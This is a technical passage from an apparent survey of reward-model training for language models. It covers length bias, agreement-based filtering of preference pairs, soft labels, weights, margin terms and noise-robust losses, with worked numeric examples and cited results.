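4. Repeat the test with a real flaw, such as one wrong figure or one missing clause.

The last step makes the results easier to interpret. If 100 words of padding raise the score by 0.5 and a wrong figure lowers it by 1.5, then 300 words of padding offset the error. Comparing the penalties for an error and an omission also shows how the model learned to weigh one against the other from incomparable pairs, and the developer can decide whether that weighting is acceptable.

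Padding makes a response slightly worse, so an ideal reward model might give it a small penalty. Fein and colleagues use the more practical standard that wordiness alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

Rewriting a response can introduce unintended changes, such as a blander tone. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method called RATE that deals with this by rewriting twice. For length, a developer would pad a response, shorten the padded version, and compare those two versions instead of using the original. Both would then carry traces of the rewriter's style.

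More than one feature is worth testing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, bold markers, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. Features harder to count matter too, because correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small assistant against a leading reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but the assistant also began to express more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in correct answers occurred without the penalty.

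Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. They recommend checking the responses an assistant produces after it is trained with the corrected reward model, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length.

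## Filtering pairs by annotator agreement

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains many forced labels can collect several labels per pair and train only on pairs where annotators agree. This removes most random choices, because annotators who choose at random seldom all pick the same response. It works poorly when annotators share a habit for breaking ties, because they often agree, and the remaining pairs make the habit look almost universal.

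### How developers set the threshold

The developer has to decide how many annotators judge each pair, how many must agree, and what to do with pairs without enough agreement. For example, up to five people scored each response for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024), and the researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most. The annotation vendor also removed people who often disagreed with the others. All the checks together discarded about half of the annotations and left 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

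Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators compare the two responses directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, because the researchers wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make people look for small differences. They then filtered the pairs in three steps:

1. Keep the three most similar annotations for each pair.
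2. Drop the pair if those three are more than two points apart. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Average the three, round to the nearest whole number, and drop the pair if the result is zero. This removed 22% of the rest.

That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original set. Because the scale has no zero, a pair passes these steps only if all three retained annotations favor the same response. Two annotators who favor different responses can be within two points of each other only if they answered −1 and 1, and the mean of any mixture of three such answers rounds to zero.

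However, requiring three selected annotations to agree is a much weaker filter than requiring all five annotators to agree. If undecided annotators each call one response slightly better at random, adding annotators makes the pair more likely to pass. It passes 25% of the time with three annotators, 63% with four, and always with five, because at least three of the five must pick the same response.

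Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878 after filtering, and they take the final figure as a sign of reliable data. Much of the rise is automatic, because the filter removes disagreeing annotations before anyone measures agreement. If five annotators flipped coins for each pair, their kappa after filtering would be 1. Wang and colleagues used the same steps for HelpSteer3, so its kappa of 0.890 has the same problem.

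Some developers settle disagreements instead of dropping the pairs. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, two annotators worked on each prompt independently. When they disagreed, they discussed the case using written guidelines and passed serious disagreements up a chain that ended with the model's developers.

A developer can also drop annotators instead of pairs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports a simulation in which users differed in how attentively they compared responses. Training only on data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the average reward by over 10% and the win rate by about 5%, despite the smaller dataset. This kind of filter should remove people who answer at random, but someone who always picks the longer response could easily pass as attentive.

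Filtering by stated preference strength takes fewer labels than filtering by agreement, since it needs only one per pair. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences from their training data, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where an annotator had called one response "much better". This filter can also remove pairs that an agreement filter would keep. If all the annotators fall back on length, they will agree, but each will probably report only a slight preference. However, annotators have to report strength consistently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company mostly chose the middle strength, while annotators from another more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that training by the companies or easier prompts could explain the difference.

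### What gets through

The table compares several rules on three kinds of pairs. In coin-flip pairs, each annotator chooses at random. In shared-habit pairs, each undecided annotator picks the longer response 80% of the time. In clear-preference pairs, 95% of annotators prefer the same response on its merits. The last row assumes that everyone reports a slight preference.

| Rule | Coin flips kept | Shared-habit pairs kept | How often the longer response wins in those | Clear preferences kept |
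| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of two agree | 50% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Three of three agree | 25% | 52% | 98% | 86% |
| At least four of five agree | 38% | 74% | 99% | 98% |
| Five of five agree | 6% | 33% | 99.9% | 77% |
| Three most similar of five agree | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree removes three-quarters of the pairs they decide at random, but only one-seventh of the pairs with a clear preference. It also removes about half of the pairs they decide by a shared habit of choosing the longer response. Among the shared-habit pairs that remain, however, the longer response wins 98% of the time, up from 80% before filtering.

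The filter inflates margins even when annotators share no habit. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the more complete summary in a group of similar pairs, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. Three annotators will unanimously pick the more complete summary 34% of the time and the other one 3% of the time. Among the unanimous pairs, the more complete summary wins 93% of the time, and the fitted margin is 2.54. Requiring three annotators to agree cubes the odds, which triples the margin. A developer who uses this filter should check calibration on unfiltered pairs, because the inflated margins will look correct on filtered ones.

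In the earlier example, 30% of pairs were undecidable, and annotators picked the longer response in 80% of those. Training on single labels gave weights of 0.93 for length and 3.30 for quality, while training on only the unanimous pairs gives 4.12 and 12.26. Before filtering, a response one unit lower in quality needed 3.5 extra units of length to outscore the better one, but after filtering it needs only 3.0. The filter made the length bias slightly worse, even though it removed almost half of the undecidable pairs that caused it.

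HelpSteer3 shows that a length bias can survive agreement filtering. A reward model trained on its English data picked a concise right answer over a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual data, which went through the same filter, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. The size of the bias evidently depends on the characteristics of the annotators and responses.

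A more direct remedy is to filter pairs before anyone labels them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers filtered candidate pairs by the difference in length and in the number of emojis, so that the reward model would not overfit to such features. Annotators can't use length to break a tie between equally long responses, but they may use another feature instead. The researchers therefore also compared how often various stylistic features appeared in chosen and rejected responses.

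### Filtering with reward models instead of people

Most datasets have one label per pair, so some developers estimate agreement from reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data and measured every pair's margin in each of them. It used the average margin as the strength of the preference and the spread as a measure of the models' disagreement. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning the models on average favoured the response the annotator had rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16% of the pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of those in the middle and 96% of those with the highest.

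The method can find mislabelled pairs because each model learns from the whole dataset, and an isolated mistake conflicts with what the other labels imply. But it becomes circular if annotators share a tie-breaker, such as length, because all ten models learn from the same labels and so learn to reward it. On undecidable pairs, they will give a positive margin when the annotator picked the longer response and a negative one when the annotator picked the shorter, and the small spread between models will look like certainty.

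In the example with 30% undecidable pairs, dropping every pair with a negative margin would remove the 5% of clear pairs with the wrong label, but also every undecidable pair in which the shorter response won. The winners' average lead in length would rise from 0.18 to 0.27. Swapping those labels instead would raise it to 0.30. GPT-4's agreement is weak evidence against this problem, because AI judges tend to favour longer responses too. *Secrets of RLHF* itself warns that the pairs with the strongest preferences may contain simple patterns.

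A filter on low margins can also drop pairs with an obvious winner, if the models can't check the fact that decides them.

Reward models trained on other data avoid some of this circularity. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses two reward models to decide whether to keep or swap each label. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it swapped, compared with 69% and 57% for a single older reward model. That is good evidence that the pipeline corrects mistakes, but the checkers could use the same tie-breaker as the original annotators.

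### Filtered and unfiltered training compared

Nie and colleagues ran the most direct test. Three people judged each pair in a sample of user conversations, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the data. The table gives the results for models that score each response separately.

| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous test pairs | Accuracy on all test pairs, one random label each |
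| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline without this training | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| All three labels for every pair | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random label for every pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

The filter made almost no difference. A second type of model, which reads both responses together, did slightly better on the unanimous pairs with the filter (72.9%) than with all labels (72.1%) or one label (72.5%). Nie and colleagues do not report the number of pairs, and differences this small could be noise.

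The accuracies also allow a rough estimate of how much data the filter discarded. If both test sets came from the same pairs and the models did little better than chance where annotators split two to one, roughly 40% of pairs were unanimous. Training on those alone would then have worked about as well as training on all the pairs. Nie and colleagues point out that engaging conversation is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Testing on unanimous pairs would also treat any habit the annotators shared as correct.

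Automated filters have shown larger gains. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets. For each comparison, Llama 3 8B was trained with DPO and a separate reward model scored its responses. The table gives average scores for three of the methods. The first uses six public reward models and drops a pair when most of them favour the rejected response. The other two follow *Secrets of RLHF* and use eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. One drops the pairs with the lowest average margins, and the other swaps their labels.

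| Dataset | No cleaning | Dropped by six outside models | Dropped by the dataset's own models | Swapped by the dataset's own models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 6.53 | 5.21 |

The vote of outside models was the only one of the three that helped on every dataset, and it raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. Dropping pairs generally worked better than swapping labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, so neither label would have been much use.

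Yeh and Li put the best removal rate at 20–30%, but the average scores only partly support this. On UltraFeedback, using the dataset's own models to remove 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs gave scores of 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73, all below the score without cleaning. The table's figures for this method are also biased upward, because Yeh and Li tried all four rates and reported the best result.

They think the vote beats a single AI judge partly because it removes more pairs with responses of similar quality, but it should remove fewer. A single judge that guesses on such a pair will drop it half the time, while at least four of six models guessing independently will disagree with the label only 34% of the time. The gains more likely come from removing clearly wrong labels, so the gains are weak evidence about forced choices.

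A filter can also rely on the confidence of a single small model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF, and a model about ten times larger trained on the new labels. A separate reward model was used to judge the larger model's accuracy, which was 70.0% with the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident, 66.7% with all of the small model's labels and 65.7% with the original human labels. The small model may be most confident about pairs with obvious surface differences, so the gain doesn't show that the filter removed a shared tie-breaker.

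### What the filter discards

The most visible effect of filtering is the loss of data. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, compared AI-written answers to legal questions and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after discarding ties. The ties came from a fixed rule, not from human disagreement. An AI judge labelled each answer separately, and the rule compared the labels in order: whether the model should have answered at all, then faithfulness to the sources, correctness and completeness. The rule would pick tenancy summary A over B because it puts accuracy ahead of completeness. It therefore settles many incomparable pairs by a stated priority instead of an annotator's habit. Discarding the ties did not balance the lengths of the remaining answers, and training on additional length-balanced pairs substantially improved the results.

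Agreement filters also discard difficult pairs, including some in which one response is clearly better. Suppose the wrong deposit in summary B makes it clearly worse, but only 30% of annotators check the figure, and 80% of the rest pick B because it is more complete. B then gets 56% of the labels. Three annotators will be unanimous on 26% of such pairs, and B wins 67% of those, so filtering raises the share of wrong labels from 56% to 67%. In 66% of all such pairs, at least one of the three annotators will have found the error, and a discussion like the one in *Cheems* would let that person point it out.

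Filtering reduces the share of minority preferences in the same way. If 30% of annotators prefer short answers to a certain type of question, short answers win 30% of the labels before filtering and 7% after it. Some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sorted were about when an assistant should refuse a request. If a developer drops those pairs, the reward model learns about refusals only from cases where annotators agreed.

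Finally, a reward model trained only on pairs whose annotators agreed has no training examples of pairs without a winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their filtered data to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which Zhang and colleagues later tested on MultiPref. The average margin between the model's scores for two responses was 7.33 when annotators agreed on a preference and 3.48 when most of them called the pair a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 3.48 implies a 97% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The filter may not be the main cause of the large margin on ties, because the model was also trained on absolute helpfulness scores and there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

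### When a smaller dataset trains a better model

Advocates of filtering reply that a small, clean dataset can beat a large, noisy one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point out that Llama 3 70B models trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% on a hard test of chat responses, where guessing gives 50%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%, although HelpSteer2 has about one-fifteenth as many pairs. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so the higher score can't be attributed to filtering alone.

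The case for filtering is strongest when the original labels contain many mistakes. Yeh and Li tested five starting models and found that dropping pairs based on a vote of outside models raised the average score for all five on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, for three on UltraFeedback and for only two on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's developers had already removed the pairs with high disagreement, which probably left fewer mistakes in the data.

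Whether it is worth filtering out coin flips depends on whether the extra labels already exist. As a rule of thumb for weak preferences, N pairs with a share c of coin flips give about as precise an estimate as (1 − c)²N pairs with none. If 20% are coin flips, 10,000 pairs are worth about 6,400 clean ones. A perfect filter would leave 8,000 clean pairs, so filtering would help if the labels were already there. But three labels for each of 10,000 pairs cost as much as one label for each of 30,000, and those 30,000 pairs would be worth about 19,200 clean ones. A developer with a fixed budget will therefore usually do better to label more pairs once. Consistent with this, Nie and colleagues found that one random label per pair worked as well as three.

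In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend filtering mainly when the problem is confined to particular annotators or pairs that the developer can identify. Otherwise, they warn, filtering may discard valid information along with the noise. Developers can also give doubtful pairs less weight instead of dropping them. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained on 155,577 Arena pairs and got a lower test loss with learned weights (0.578) than with the best subset-selection method (0.619).

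If annotators share a tie-breaker, the developer would do better to drop slight preferences, match the two responses on length before labeling, or let annotators report no preference.

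## Soft labels, weights and margins in the loss

A filter either keeps a pair at full weight or drops it. A developer can instead keep every pair and change the loss so that a doubtful label moves the scores less, or stops moving them once the gap between them reaches a smaller margin.

The table shows how several losses push m, A's margin over B, when the label favours response A. A positive push raises m.

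| Loss | Formula | Push on the margin | Where the push stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | −log σ(m) | 1 − σ(m) | Never |
| Soft label p | −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m) | p − σ(m) | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Weight w | −w log σ(m) | w(1 − σ(m)) | Never |
| Margin term k | −log σ(m − k) | 1 − σ(m − k) | Never |
| Noise correction for flip rate ε | [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) | (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − σ(m) | Never |

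### Soft labels compared with weights

Suppose a developer believes that 70% of annotators would prefer tenancy summary B to summary A. The developer could train on a soft label of p = 0.7, or record B as the winner and multiply the loss by a weight. A natural weight is 2p − 1, here 0.4, because it gives both methods the same initial gradient if the reward model starts by scoring the summaries equally.

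| Margin in B's favour | Push from a soft label of 0.7 | Push from a hard label with weight 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 2 | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| 4 | −0.28 | +0.01 |

Weighting slows overconfidence but doesn't stop it. In the earlier calculation, a memorised label reached a margin of 2 after about 8 passes through the data, and with a weight of 0.4 it takes about 20. The soft label, by contrast, reduces the margin once it exceeds 0.85.

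Giving the same weight to every pair in a group of similar pairs with conflicting labels also doesn't change the margin the model learns for them. If 70% of the labels favour the more complete summary, the margin still settles at 0.85. The weight only determines how much the group counts when it conflicts with other data.

The choice between a soft label and a weight matters most at p = 0.5. A weight of zero removes the pair's effect on training, whereas a soft label of 0.5 pushes the margin toward zero, which teaches the model that the responses are equally good. That is right for a tie, but for an incomparable pair it sets how much an error counts against an omission, at a rate no annotator endorsed. A weight of zero is therefore safer for incomparable pairs, although the model may still give them arbitrary margins. A developer who can't tell ties from incomparable pairs could use a soft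 label of 0.5 with a reduced weight.

### Turning votes and ratings into targets

With many votes per pair, the soft label can be the share that chose each response. With few votes, that share is unreliable. Three annotators choosing at random can never produce a share of 0.5, and a quarter of the time all three agree, which again makes the loss-minimizing margin infinite. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side. A 3–0 result then becomes 4–1, which gives a soft label of 0.8 and a margin of 1.39.

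Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained on images that many people had labelled, using one actual vote at a time instead of the average of the votes. The loss is the same on average, but this method beat soft labels when each image had only a few votes, and matched them when the full distribution was available. For a pair with a 2–1 vote, the method would use the majority label in two passes out of three. It wouldn't help with a 3–0 vote that arose by chance.

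Kim and colleagues derive soft labels from ratings. The target for the higher-rated response is σ(γ × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two ratings and γ is a constant they tune for accuracy on held-out data. With γ at 0.5, equal ratings give a target of 0.5, a one-point gap gives 0.62 and a four-point gap gives 0.88.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback scored 74.6 on RewardBench with soft labels and 73.3 with hard labels. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 65.7 with soft labels and 63.6 with hard labels. When researchers used the reward models to pick the best of many responses, the quality of the chosen response kept rising with the number of candidates under soft labels, but peaked at 64 candidates under hard labels.

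They also tested the method with DPO and scored the models on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. With targets based on Reddit users' votes, soft labels raised the starting model's score from 6.84 to 7.23, while hard labels lowered it to 6.49. On UltraFeedback the gap was much smaller (7.53 with soft labels, 7.40 with hard) and may be noise, because dropping only the 6% of pairs with equal ratings changed the hard-label score by far more, from 7.40 to 6.93.

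For datasets without ratings, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from how similar the two responses are. This is reasonable for near-duplicates, but it would fail on incomparable pairs, which can differ greatly without either being better.

Soft labels can also come from a single annotator's stated strength of preference. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, map five answers, from "worse" to "better", to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They prove that finer scales make learning from limited data more reliable, provided the average answer to each pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. To help meet that condition, they propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

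That instruction matters because how strongly people prefer a response is different from how many people prefer it. Nearly everyone would say that correcting one typo makes a summary slightly better, so the right target is about 0.95. An annotator who reports how much better the summary is, instead of how many people would agree, gives a target of 0.75.

Label smoothing needs no such figure because it gives every label the same soft target. A target of 0.9 caps the margin at 2.2 on every pair, which is too low where 99% of people agree and far too high where nobody has a preference. Kim and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered the UltraFeedback score from 7.40 to 7.12 with a target of either 0.9 or 0.8.

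### Margin terms

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators had to choose a response and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". In the loss, Meta subtracted a constant from the difference between the two responses' reward scores, using a larger constant for stronger preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 3, 2, 1 and 0 as one set of constants that Meta tried.

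At a margin of 2, the loss gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.12 for an ordinary label and 0.73 for a label with a k of 3. The term therefore widens the margins of clear pairs, but it doesn't narrow those of doubtful pairs, because a k of 0 gives the ordinary loss. Consistent with this, Meta found that the term improved accuracy mainly on pairs that were easy to separate. Lambert reports that Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after the gains diminished at larger scale, and that using preference strength in training has not become standard.

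The Llama 2 results also suggest that annotators settled doubtful pairs almost at random, or by cues that the reward model couldn't detect. The helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of the "significantly better" choices but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better/unsure" ones. If annotators had picked the longer response in 80% of the second group, a model could have learned to predict most of those choices. Any developer with strength ratings can run the same check.

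Adaptive margins replace the annotator's rating with a model's own estimate. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) bases k on the reward model's confidence, to save the cost of human ratings. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, base it on how readily the underlying language model would write each response:

k = (language-modelling loss on the rejected response) − (loss on the chosen response)

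If the model rates the chosen response as much more natural, k is large and training requires a wide margin. If it rates the rejected one as more natural, k is negative and the label counts for less. Their reward model for role-playing chatbots ranked responses 13% better than an ordinary one, though it also benefited from extra data that they selected and rewrote automatically.

Neither method detects an incomparable pair. The language model might score one tenancy summary as much more natural than the other, which would set a wide margin where annotators had no preference. The *ChARM* formula also sums the loss over tokens, so k depends partly on which response is longer.

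### Losses that assume a true label

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every pair has a true label, which is randomly flipped with probability ε. Its noise-corrected loss multiplies the loss for the observed label by 1 − ε, subtracts ε times the loss for the opposite label, and divides by 1 − 2ε. On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. The paper treats ε as known in its proofs and chooses it in practice by testing on held-out data.

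The correction moves the target probability in the opposite direction from label smoothing. With ε at 0.1, smoothing lowers the target from 1 to 0.9, while the correction raises it to 1.125, which no margin can reach. The gradient on the margin never falls below 0.125 in size, so the margin on a memorised label keeps growing at a steady rate. When similar pairs have conflicting labels and a share p favours A, the margin settles where σ(m) equals (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), as long as that is below 1. If p is 0.7 and ε is 0.1, the corrected probability is 0.75.

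This formula only partly fits coin-flip labels. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 annotators prefer A and 60 flip coins, so A gets 70 votes. Half of the coin flips go to B, which makes ε 0.3 and the corrected probability 100%. Everyone with a preference did prefer A, but the loss now keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, even though most annotators couldn't decide. An incomparable pair has no true label to recover, and if nobody has a preference, ε is one half and the formula divides by zero.

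In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to supply the true labels. They then flipped 40% of the labels. The table shows the average score of the final reviews, where 1 is the most positive.

| Labels and loss | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
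| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Flipped labels, label smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Flipped labels, noise correction | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The correction works for the problem it was designed for. But before flipping any labels, the researchers removed pairs whose true scores were within 0.1 of each other, so the experiment contained no ties or incomparable pairs.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, object that developers rarely know the flip rate. They propose symmetric losses, such as σ(−m), for which the loss for a label and the loss for its opposite always sum to the same constant. At any margin m, a label for A and a label for B therefore have equal and opposite gradients, so training always moves the margin toward the majority label. They prove that these losses give the right ranking as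 long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

However, the right ranking doesn't imply sensible margins. Coin-flip labels pull any margin back towards zero under the ordinary loss, but their effects cancel at every margin under a symmetric loss, so an arbitrary preference between two incomparable responses can survive any number of random labels. The proof also leaves out ties and requires error rates below 50%. That limit excludes one of the paper's examples of biased labelling, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers, because this annotator is wrong every time the other answer is better.

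### Learning what "slightly better" means

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose margin terms, weights and soft labels by hand, with no model of how people use a rating scale. They assume instead that annotators divide the range of possible margins into bands, such as "slightly better" or "better", and they learn the boundaries together with the scores:

P(answer at or below level k) = σ(ζ_k − m)

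Here ζ_k is the upper boundary of level k. If the "slightly better" band runs from 0 to 2, the loss for that label is lowest at a margin of 1, so training reduces margins above 1. The top band has no upper limit, so the margins of the strongest preferences can keep growing. The researchers add a penalty on large boundaries because otherwise scaling up all scores and boundaries together can keep lowering the loss.

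The model also has a band for "about equal". If the labelling form doesn't offer that answer, the best fit shrinks the band to zero width. Training will then pull an incomparable pair labelled "slightly better" toward the middle of the neighbouring band, on whichever side the annotator happened to choose.

The researchers trained reward models from three starting models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table shows the average of the six accuracies for each loss. The last column covers the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

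| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench, all pairs | RM-Bench, wrong answer has the richer style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin term | 75.4% | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Weights | 76.8% | 62.0% | 39.1% |
| Soft labels from stated strength | 73.8% | 59.9% | 34.2% |
| Learned bands | 78.5% | 63.8% | 39.3% |

Learned bands did best on average, though not in every combination, and soft labels did worst. This is evidence against soft labels built from stated strength, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't measure whether the margins were the right size. The comparison also leaves out the ordinary loss. Models trained with each of the four losses did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the richer style, so none of the losses removed the bias towards length and formatting.

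In a separate test against the ordinary loss, the model with learned bands made 282 errors instead of 433, and the average margin on those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The researchers conclude that its remaining errors are low-confidence. Part of the fall could reflect a smaller scale, because the penalty on boundaries keeps scores small. Dividing all of a model's scores by eight would shrink its error margins just as much. The results on held-out labels are better evidence. The model predicted the annotators' exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted bands afterwards to models trained with the other losses, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%.

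### Predicting a spread instead of one score

A single score per response can't distinguish a pair that all annotators find equal from one that divides them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each response, which makes the difference between two rewards a distribution as well. The probability that this difference falls between −0.5 and 0.5 is the predicted share of ties. Differences from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction count as slight preferences, and larger ones count as significant preferences. The models are trained to match these predicted shares to all the annotators' answers. The researchers also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5.

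The test measured how well the models could distinguish pairs with significantly diverging preferences from pairs on which annotators agreed. The metric, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
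| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all answers | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Score classifier | – | 0.648 |

The best distributional models beat ordinary ones by about 0.16 AUROC on both datasets. The mean-and-variance model did so without losing accuracy on MultiPref (66.4% against 66.3%). But an AUROC of 0.65 still means that about one such comparison in three is ranked wrongly, so these models are better suited to flagging pairs for review than to deciding automatically what to do with them.

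Forced labels alone would not be enough to train reward models that predict both a mean and a spread well. The chance that A wins depends only on the ratio of the mean difference to the spread, so doubling both leaves that chance unchanged, and labels that record only the winner can't distinguish the two cases. The version trained only on winners, without ties or preference strength, did worse on both measures.

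*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a model that assigns each response a probability for every rating on a scale. A wide spread represents uncertainty, and several peaks represent disagreement between annotators. The loss maximises the probability that the chosen response gets a strictly higher rating than the rejected one, which pushes chosen responses to the top of the scale and rejected ones to the bottom. A single forced label can therefore produce false certainty in this model too. The model also can't fit a forced label while predicting a certain tie. If it gave both responses a 7 with probability 1, the probability of either one winning would be zero.

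### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use signs of preference strength without turning them into numbers. They assume only that a stronger signal means a stronger preference within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. The method works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons, for example by annotator, so that a slow reader isn't compared with a fast one.
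2. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, using response time, agreement or stated strength.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a margin fixed at zero to the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that its margins reproduce the ranking.

With one comparison per group, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With two comparisons, the stronger one has an initial gradient of 0.67 and the weaker one 0.17, instead of 0.50 each. If the stronger pair has a margin of 4, the weaker pair's margin settles at about 2. The loss doesn't limit the stronger margin, and as it grows, the weaker one grows about half as fast, so doubtful comparisons get smaller margins than clear ones but can still end up with large margins.

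On MultiPref, ranking by the agreement of four annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary loss, averaged over 30 training runs. It also matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Ranking by response time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded times included answering other questions about each pair.

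Agreement therefore looks like the most useful signal, but it requires four labels per pair. The researchers did not compare their method with soft labels made from the same four votes, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than the ranking. They also discarded ties, which could have supplied examples of the weakest preferences.

### When annotators share a tie-breaker

All these methods reduce the influence of doubtful labels only if the confidence figure is low where annotators had no preference. A shared tie-breaker can make it high. Suppose annotators who can't decide pick the longer response 80% of the time:

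- **Votes** give a soft label of about 0.8 for the longer response, and the model learns the habit exactly. Annotators will often agree on such pairs, which *ResponseRank* would then rank among the strongest preferences.
- **Response time** may be short, because picking the longer response is quick. A fast choice then looks like a firm one.
- **A model's confidence** is high if the model learned the habit from the same labels, as with the ensembles used for filtering.
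- **Stated strength** can stay low, because annotators can still mark the preference as slight.

Stated strength is therefore the most promising of the four. The next table applies it to the earlier example, in which 30% of pairs are undecidable and 95% of labels on the other pairs favour the better response. The table assumes that annotators give undecidable pairs the lowest strength and all other pairs the highest. The last column shows how many extra units of length a response needs to outscore one that is a unit better.

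| Loss | Weight on length | Weight on quality | Extra length needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.5 |
| Label smoothing, target 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 0.55 | 3.08 | 5.6 |
| Margin terms of 3 and 0 | 0.93 | 6.24 | 6.7 |
| Soft labels of 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.20 | 2.27 | 11 |

Soft labels do best here, although Afsharrad and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that real strength ratings help less. The margin term leaves the weight on length unchanged but nearly doubles the weight on quality, which makes the model badly overconfident on the clear pairs. If annotators instead rated one response in each undecidable pair "slightly better" (k = 1), the margin term would raise the weight on length to 1.56.

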